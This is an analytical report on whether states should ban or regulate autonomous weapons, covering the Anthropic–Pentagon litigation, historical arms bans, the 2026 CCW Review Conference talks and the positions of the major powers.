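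Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law against sabotage by adversaries. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a D.C. Circuit majority reached the opposite result under a 2018 law on government purchasing and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers suppliers that might manipulate a product, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

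On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in force for now.

The courts ruled on the government's powers over a supplier, not on whether limits on autonomous weapons are wise, but the dispute still gives some evidence of the Pentagon's reasons. Anthropic's limits applied only to its own products, so the Pentagon could avoid them by buying another company's model. It made a deal with OpenAI on the day it blacklisted Anthropic, and by September it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers. Since the limits could not have prevented the Pentagon from developing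 autonomous weapons, its main objection was probably to a supplier deciding how it could use AI.

The dispute also complicates the argument that limits weaken a country against its rivals. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported a rehearing, arguing in part that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Punishing a supplier for its terms may discourage other good suppliers from working with the government. It may also encourage suppliers to compete by dropping their safeguards, which Luke Barnes of New York University described to *Foreign Policy* as a "race to the bottom".

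The "any lawful use" clause also prohibits only what the law prohibits. The United States has no specific law against autonomous weapons, so the clause lets the Pentagon use them. If the country joined a treaty banning some of these weapons, the clause would no longer permit the use of those.

### What earlier bans did to innovation

Several earlier bans covered weapons based on useful civilian technology. In 1995 the members of the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The ban left surgeons and manufacturers free to use lasers, and armies could still use them to measure distances and guide bombs. It also permitted dazzlers, which blind people only temporarily, so armies could get much the same effect with less suffering. CNAS considers this an important reason for the ban's success. The members also defined the banned weapon by the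 injury it was meant to cause, instead of by technical details that might change.

The ban on dropping weapons from balloons did not last. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, states agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons, or by similar new methods, for five years. William Crozier, an American army officer and delegate, argued for the time limit. He said the balloons of the day could not be steered and would hit soldiers and civilians alike. His argument that better balloons might one day strike accurately and shorten battles was an early version of the humanitarian case for autonomous weapons.

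After the five years ran out, states renewed the ban in 1907, but Germany, France and Russia did not join, and the ban did not apply in any war involving a country that had not joined. Italian airmen dropped bombs in Libya in 1911, and both sides bombed cities in the First World War. States had accepted the ban when bombing from the air was nearly useless, and lost interest in it as bombing became valuable. The ban did not hold back aviation, however. The Wright brothers made their first powered flight in 1903, while the ban was in force.

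The conventions on biological and chemical weapons are a better test of how arms control affects a large industry. Both define a weapon mainly by its purpose, so companies may work with dangerous microbes or toxic chemicals for peaceful reasons. The biological convention took effect in 1975, and almost all of the modern biotechnology industry has grown up since then. Its first genetically engineered medicine, human insulin, went on sale in 1982. The main American chemical trade association supported the chemical convention, which took effect in 1997. Staying out would have hurt exporters, because members restrict trade in some chemicals with non-members.

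These examples don't show that the treaties placed no burden on industry. Chemical companies have to file declarations and admit inspectors. The biological convention has no inspections, so it could hardly have burdened companies much. Nobody can observe how the two industries would have grown without the treaties. But if bans on weapons usually crippled related civilian technology, it would be hard to explain why both industries did so well.

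The four bans differ in ways that matter for autonomous weapons.

| Weapon | Military value | Substitutes | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Low | Dazzlers and ordinary weapons | By intended injury |
| Bombs from balloons | Low in 1899, high once aircraft improved | Artillery, within its range | By method, with a time limit |
| Biological weapons | Low for most armies, because effects are slow and hard to control | Conventional and nuclear weapons | By purpose |
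| Chemical weapons | Moderate | Conventional weapons | By purpose |
| Drones that choose their own targets | Probably high where jamming is heavy | Partial | None agreed |

The greatest difference is military value. Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, two legal scholars whose work CNAS reviews, both treat a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important influence on whether limits succeed. By this measure, autonomous drones look more similar to aircraft in 1907 than to lasers in 1995.

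States sometimes ban weapons even when they are useful. Chemical weapons force enemy troops to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. Most states gave up chemical weapons anyway, because of the suffering they cause, an ancient taboo against poison and the fear that an enemy would respond in kind. The idea of a machine choosing whom to kill disturbs many people, but that feeling is much newer than the taboo against poison and may not restrain an army that is losing.

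A narrow ban is more realistic because armies have substitutes. Terminal guidance and fibre-optic cables already help drones get past jamming while a person chooses the target. Neither replaces a drone that searches for targets deep behind the front with no radio link, so an army would lose some capability under a narrow ban, but much less than under a ban on all AI guidance.

A ban on autonomous weapons could also define them by their purpose, for example as weapons meant to select and attack people without a human decision. CNAS thinks early bans last longer when they focus on intent. But intent is harder to establish for a drone than for a blinding laser, because a software setting may be the only difference between a drone that needs a human decision to attack and one that doesn't.

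### The case for waiting

Christopher Ford, who had recently been the most senior American official for arms control, argued in 2021 that people did not yet understand autonomous weapons well enough to regulate them effectively. He doubted that states could define the problem, verify that others were complying, or trust Russia and China to obey. He also pointed out that the law already applies to these weapons. The United States reviews the legality of new weapons before deploying them, and the people who use a weapon remain responsible for what it does. He thought a badly designed treaty could be worse than none, because it would restrain only the states that complied with it.

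History supports his worry about definitions. The 1899 conference also banned projectiles whose purpose was to spread poisonous gas. Germany got around the wording in the First World War by releasing gas from canisters, which were not projectiles. At the League of Nations, delegates proposed measuring air power by total engine horsepower, by the weight aircraft could lift or by the number of air force personnel. Each government preferred the measure that suited its own air force. All three measures would badly underestimate a modern force of cheap drones.

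A definition of autonomous weapons could age just as fast. A rule that defined them by their specialised AI chips would have missed recent Russian drones that run on a hobbyist's computer. A definition based on AI itself would be too broad. CNAS compares a promise of "no AI" in war to a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. But states then could still regulate particular products of industry, such as submarines and exploding bullets, and states now could do the same for particular uses of AI.

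There is also a general reason to wait, which is that information has value. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a new weapon has a 40 per cent chance of proving seriously harmful, in which case it does 100 units of harm unless states control it. If they ban it early and it would have been harmless, they lose 30 units of benefit. An early ban also has a 30 per cent chance of missing the harmful version, because its authors guessed wrong about the technology. The expected loss from an early ban is:

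0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 100 = 30

If states wait, they lose nothing when the weapon proves harmless. When it proves harmful, it does 10 units of harm before they act, and they then bring it under control with probability *s*. The expected loss from waiting is:

0.4 × (10 + 100 × (1 − *s*)) = 44 − 40*s*

Waiting is better if *s* is above 0.35. So even states that think a weapon may well be harmful can reasonably wait if they have a good chance of controlling it later.

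The result also depends on how easily states can correct a mistake. Collingridge doubted that anyone could predict a technology's effects, so he recommended choices that people can easily reverse. If states could relax an unnecessary ban quickly and lost only 10 units instead of 30, the expected loss from acting early would fall to 18, and waiting would be better only if *s* were above 0.65.

As a fairly modest alternative, Ford could imagine a binding agreement that would confirm that the laws of war apply to new technologies and require every state to review new weapons before deploying them and to publish its review procedures. This would restrict no particular weapon, so it could hardly stifle innovation, but it would not stop a government from approving a dangerous weapon after reviewing it. Ford also made his argument about immaturity before armies had used AI-guided weapons in large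 numbers. Governments that still want to wait for better evidence should say what evidence would be enough.

### Would states still be able to act later?

Once a weapon is widely used, more people have reasons to oppose limits on it. Companies have contracts to protect, officers have built their plans around the weapon, and soldiers may depend on it to stay alive. The Pentagon's budget request for its autonomous warfare group shows how large these interests could become.

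The dispute with Anthropic is a small example. The Pentagon worked with the company for months under terms that prohibited autonomous warfare, and nothing in the court record shows that it considered those terms a security risk at the time. It demanded their removal when it wanted to use Claude more widely. A change of policy under Hegseth may explain the demand better than growing dependence. But dependence had clearly made it harder to stop using Claude, since the military kept using it in Iran and gave itself six months to phase the model out.

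States have sometimes banned weapons that had already been widely used. The 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty followed decades of civilian deaths, which made the harm impossible to dispute. But the United States, Russia and China have joined neither, and in 2025 five European countries that border Russia decided to leave the landmine treaty. For the major powers, *s* was close to zero in both cases.

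Chemical weapons are the best counterexample to the case for acting early. Armies used them heavily in the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union later held large stockpiles, yet the United States, Russia and China all joined the convention that bans them. By then, their armed forces had other weapons they preferred. States can therefore still control a weapon later if it turns out to be less useful than its supporters hoped. Waiting is much riskier if the weapon proves both harmful and effective, because states will then be least willing to give it up, even though they have the strongest reasons to control it.

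Early rules don't need a perfect definition. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a broad ban based on purpose with lists of chemicals that its members can update. After a 2018 attack in Britain with a Novichok nerve agent, members added the Novichok agents to the strictest list in 2019. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly prohibit them from attacking people without a human decision and leave the technical details to an annex that states revise every few years.

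How a rule ends also matters. The balloon ban expired automatically, so states that had come to want bombers could simply let it lapse. If a ban stays in force until its members agree to change it, states that want the weapon have to persuade the others or leave openly.

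## What the major powers did in the autonomous weapons talks

Governments that refuse early limits on military AI mostly argue that rivals won't hold back, that nobody can verify compliance, or that rules would stifle innovation. These claims are hard to disprove, but the UN talks on autonomous weapons provide a rough test of them, because governments there have had to propose wording, object to each other's proposals and vote.

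### From a UN report to a rolling text

In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, called on states to halt work on lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on rules. The members of the CCW began informal discussions the next year, and in 2016 they set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which any member can attend. In 2019 they adopted 11 non-binding guiding principles. Two of these are that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons and that states should consider the risk of proliferation when they develop new ones.

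In 2023 the members asked the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UNODA, 2025). The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft that delegates called the rolling text because he revised it from session to session. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

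Support for turning this draft into an agreement grew quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 46 states ready to negotiate from the text at the end of 2025, and 76 by September 2026. Seventy of the 76 were CCW members, a majority of the convention's 128. The organisation monitors the talks for campaigners who want a treaty, but it names the states, so anyone can check its count.

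The GGE's last session under that mandate ended on 4 September 2026. Most countries backed the draft report, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions, according to Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). The group still adopted a report. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the final version left out some of the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

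### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want two tiers of rules, with a ban on some autonomous weapons and limits on the others. They disagree about which weapons to ban.

The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a fairly strict version in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users can't adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the kinds of target and the area and length of an attack, and require human supervision. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for similar bans, including on weapons that target people "by design or in practice", according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026).

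A weaker version would ban only weapons that nobody could use lawfully. It would allow a drone that searches for vehicles and attacks any it finds, because an army could lawfully use it on steppe that was empty except for tanks, even though releasing it over a city would be unlawful. The Red Cross version would restrict where an army could use the drone, and would ban it if it also targeted people. Ukraine's Octopus interceptors, which attack other drones, would probably remain legal under both versions.

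The phrase "in practice" matters because a weapon that targets vehicles also kills the people in them. A ban on targeting people would be easy to get around if it didn't cover such weapons.

### One objection is enough

The CCW decides by consensus, so a single member can block a text that nearly all the others accept. If each of 128 members independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it is only about 28 per cent. Under majority voting, the text would almost certainly pass.

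The CCW's most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003. In *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, Løvold (2026) reports that Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement". Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements deserve more caution than his reports of who proposed which words.

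The consensus rule also lets governments endorse a treaty they expect Russia to block, without having to decide whether to sign it. A public objection is therefore better evidence of what a government wants than a public endorsement.

### Four votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block its resolutions on autonomous weapons, but they aren't binding. The table gives the votes in its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all UN members. The full Assembly votes later, and its totals can differ slightly.

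| Year | For | Against | Abstained | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The figures for 2026 come from Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

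The resolutions became more demanding. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and in 2024 it arranged consultations in New York. By 2026 it was calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". An instrument need not be binding, so the 163 votes in favour don't mean that 163 states want a treaty.

### The United States

The United States voted yes in 2024 and no in 2025, after a change of president, but it had opposed a treaty before then. In 2021, under President Biden, it proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead. In 2023 it promoted its own political declaration on military AI and joined Britain and several other allies in submitting draft articles based on existing law, which resembled the weaker two-tier version. In 2025 it went from supporting talks and voluntary rules to opposing even a resolution that called for talks.

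Washington's position hardened further during 2026, a senior diplomat told Le Poidevin. It wanted something like guidelines and argued that the laws of war already govern these weapons. It formally approached at least six governments to win support for its view of the draft text. One diplomat took this as a sign that Washington was trying to reach consensus. That is possible, since a government content with no agreement need not have approached them.

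The United States has left itself free to build autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive dating from 2012 permits autonomous weapons if senior officials review them and commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". In August 2023, about two months before the United States voted for the first resolution, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. The 2027 budget request for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group is on a much larger scale than Replicator.

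### Russia

Russia has voted against all four resolutions. At the November 2026 conference it argued that existing law already covers autonomous technologies, according to Jurist. It also cited its 2024 working paper, in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

Russia had also used procedure before 2026. In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, it objected to the GGE's agenda, and delegates had to meet informally for part of the session. Russia also has the most immediate stake of any major power, because a treaty could restrict weapons it is already using. It is fighting a large war with drones that appear to choose their own targets, including the Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia.

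### China

China's position is the least clear. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. It abstained on the 2023 resolution and has never voted against one. In November 2026 it expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of reporting by *The Guardian*.

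However, its 2018 definition leaves very little to ban. China listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions or targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and can expand its abilities beyond what people expect.

In 2022 China also distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones that remain under human control. The Russian Molniya drone probably doesn't meet China's 2018 definition, because nothing suggests that it learns during flight. Any drone with a working stop button would also fall outside it. China could therefore give up every weapon that meets this definition and still build the swarms that its Jiutian carrier drone is meant to release.

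The rolling text's definition does not require that a weapon learn or be impossible to stop, so a binding protocol that used it would restrict China more than one based on China's own definition. Because the United States and Russia prevented negotiations on such a protocol, China has not had to say whether it would accept the broader definition.

### Israel, India and three European powers

**Israel** abstained in 2023 but voted against the resolutions in 2025 and 2026. It has sold autonomous weapons for decades. Its Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area, detects enemy radar and dives into it without an operator choosing the target. A ban on weapons that target people might not cover the Harpy, since it homes in on radar signals, although radars often have crews. Under a broad ban, Israel would lose an established export.

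**India** voted against the 2023 resolution, mainly because it wanted the subject to stay in the CCW, but it has not voted against one since. Le Poidevin reports that India supported the American preference for guidelines in September 2026. India has bought Harpys from Israel and hopes autonomy will help it catch up with stronger militaries, so it has reasons to oppose a ban even though it has no lead to protect.

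**Britain** voted for the 2023 resolution but has long argued that existing law is enough. It did not join the 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94 per cent of British respondents supported one. Britain has for years owned the Brimstone missile, which might fall under a broad definition of autonomous weapons because it can search a set area for armoured vehicles after launch.

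**France and Germany** helped develop the two-tier idea. In 2022 they and five other European states proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulating the rest. Both joined the call by 50 states. Yet Bot Mutiny's account of the November conference lists them, with Britain, among countries that resisted a binding law. It also says that European states generally supported a protocol or were willing to accept one. France and Germany may have wanted a protocol but been ready to settle for less, or the account may be wrong. A two-tier treaty would probably allow the Shrike drones that Germany is buying for Ukraine, because a human picks their targets.

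### Before the Review Conference

At their Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, the CCW's members had to decide what should follow the GGE's expired mandate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower version with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

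The United States favoured voluntary norms and proposed taking five years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on earlier weapons treaties, dismissed that timetable and said states could negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

Russia first objected to how observers could take part. On 12 and 13 November it refused to approve the agendas of two smaller CCW meetings unless observers spoke only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". It also wanted any single member to be able to stop them from speaking. Russia aimed these demands mainly at the European Union, an observer that had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Both meetings ended without adopting an agenda. The United States was among the countries that objected to Russia's conditions, so the two governments didn't always act together.

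On 16 November Russia also blocked the Review Conference's agenda, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

### How the text shrank

Once discussions began, most states backed a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold reconstructed how the proposal changed in closed meetings.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
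| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, adding rules where appropriate |
| Friday night | An instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
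| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

After the conference, the GGE has two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will not decide whether it is binding until the drafting is over, and any one of them can then refuse.

Replacing "protocol" with "instrument" probably weakened the text more than replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate". The change of verb angered campaigners, but it may matter less than they think. UN bodies have told committees to "elaborate" agreements that became binding treaties, as the General Assembly did in 2019 when it ordered work on a convention against cybercrime. However, that mandate specified a convention, whereas this one specifies only an instrument.

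The new mandate is still slightly stronger than the 2023 mandate, which called only for elements of an instrument. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, described the result as a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Associated Press reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "glass half full or half empty".

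At the conference's midpoint, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour. Its headline was *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but *Jurist* makes the weaker claim that these states support or are "open to" negotiating such rules. The coalition also counts 130 states that have expressed general support at some point, and its director told *Newsweek* that only about a dozen are opposed.

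### Summits and spoken promises

In February 2026, at the third international summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding declaration of principles. Britain, France and Germany were among them, but the United States and China were not. Both had endorsed the first summit's text in 2023, and the United States had also endorsed the second in 2024. The United States may have disliked particular wording, but its refusal makes its stated preference for voluntary rules over a treaty less convincing.

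Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the week of the Geneva conference. According to Bot Mutiny, the US told the conference that they had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

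According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. The Chinese phrase covers AI in general and doesn't mention weapons.

By contrast, after Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, the White House published their agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover far more decisions, but other governments could quote the Lima agreement. Under Bessent's version, an army could claim to comply if an officer approved a day's drone missions each morning, and without a text, nobody can say whether that would count.

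### Which reasons fit the record?

The most prominent argument against a treaty was that the laws of war already suffice, but Russia's conduct fits that argument poorly. By Friday afternoon, the proposed protocol would mostly have specified and codified those laws. A government that accepts them should have had little to lose from a text restating them, but Russia reportedly still objected to negotiations of any kind. Russia could reply that codifying a law also interprets it, and that other states might choose the interpretation, but that would be a reason to negotiate hard over the wording rather than to refuse to negotiate.

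Rivalry explains the American position better than the Russian one. No US government is likely to accept binding limits on its drones while Russia refuses them. But a state worried only about its rivals could propose a treaty that takes effect once the United States, Russia and China have all joined. The CCW is a good place to propose one because all three belong to it. Neither Washington nor Moscow is known to have made such an offer. The United States could also have responded to China's stated willingness by finding out what China would accept, but the US position hardened instead.

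The objections reported from Geneva were about legal form, procedure and whether new law was needed. If verification had been the main obstacle, opponents would probably have asked for inspections or proposed ways of checking attacks. This suggests that doubts about cheating were not what kept delegates from starting treaty negotiations. Those doubts may still have been sincere, because delegates never got as far as discussing how to enforce a treaty.

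The fear of stifling innovation fits Russia's explanation of its 2024 vote, but not the choices Russia faced in November, because a mandate to restate the laws of war would not have affected civilian robotics. American budgets and strategy do show that the United States wants to develop military AI quickly, but this is better described as wanting a free hand, which is how the Associated Press characterised the aims of both countries.

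Russia's concern with its status relative to other powers probably explains part of its behaviour. The two meetings it stalled on 12 and 13 November were about mines, booby traps and unexploded munitions. If it was willing to stall those over the European Union's speaking rights, its obstruction at the Review Conference can't all have been about AI. But the dispute over observers doesn't explain why it later rejected the words "prohibitions and restrictions" on Saturday morning.

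The consensus rule explains how a few states prevailed over roughly 100, but not why they wanted to. The General Assembly votes in New York help to separate these two questions, because the United States and Russia voted no even though no country has a veto there.

The opponents also worked hard on the text. At the GGE's session in March 2026, 26 countries made five or more statements. According to Automated Decision Research, eight of them don't support a binding instrument and 13 do. If there are only about a dozen opponents worldwide, most of them were among the most active speakers, compared with about a tenth of the 130 supporters. This comparison is a little unfair to the supporters, many of whom spoke through groups or don't belong to the CCW. Still, governments would have had less reason to put so much effort into weakening a treaty they thought would be meaningless.

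The simplest explanation for Russia's conduct is that it uses these weapons in a war and does not want limits on them. The United States seems to want to keep the option of building them, and rivalry makes that option more valuable. China's conduct is consistent with wanting credit for supporting a ban while giving up little, but it is also consistent with sincere support.

### A treaty without the major powers

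States that want binding rules could negotiate them outside the CCW, as they have done twice after disappointment there. In October 1996, Canada invited states to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel landmines, and they adopted one 11 months later. Norway started a similar process on cluster munitions in February 2007, and it produced a treaty in 15 months. If states began such talks on autonomous weapons in January 2027 and also took 15 months, they would have a treaty by April 2028, before the GGE's new mandate ends. Grete Herlofson, who leads the Norwegian Red Cross, has urged Norway to prepare for this.

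Both bans have had large effects on the states that joined. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and members of the cluster munitions treaty finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023. The bans also influenced some outsiders. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, said in 2016 that it would stop making them, partly because of the political climate.

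That influence weakened when a large war began. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States, which never joined either ban, sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and landmines in 2024. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) reports new threats of cluster munition procurement and proliferation. Five European states have also decided to leave the landmine treaty, which shows that fear of invasion can lead even members to abandon a ban.

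A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would start from a worse position. The countries that use these weapons most would stay outside, at least while the war in Ukraine lasts. Destroying a stockpile would not prove that a member had disarmed, because a software update can turn a permitted drone into a banned one. Deaths from autonomous weapons are also harder to identify than deaths from landmines, as the investigation in Zaporizhzhia showed.

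Such a treaty would also do little at first to slow the spread of these weapons. Turkey, Israel, the United States and China are among the leading suppliers of armed drones, and none seems likely to join soon. Members could at least forbid their own companies to sell autonomous weapons that target people, refuse to host foreign ones, and train their armies to have a person decide on each attack. European members of NATO would also have to decide how to fight alongside American forces following different rules. The cluster munitions treaty offers a precedent because it allows joint operations with non-members.

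The strongest argument for going ahead is that a treaty would set a definition and a standard, and states could join it later. It would also be open to countries outside the CCW. Egypt, which signed the convention but never ratified it, protested loudly on the last day in Geneva against excluding non-members from the negotiations.

The Arms Trade Treaty may be a better model than either ban, because it regulates weapons instead of abolishing them. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in March 2013, and the General Assembly adopted it by vote a few days later. The United States signed but never ratified it, and in 2019 announced that it no longer intended to. Russia did not join. China abstained in the vote but joined in 2020.
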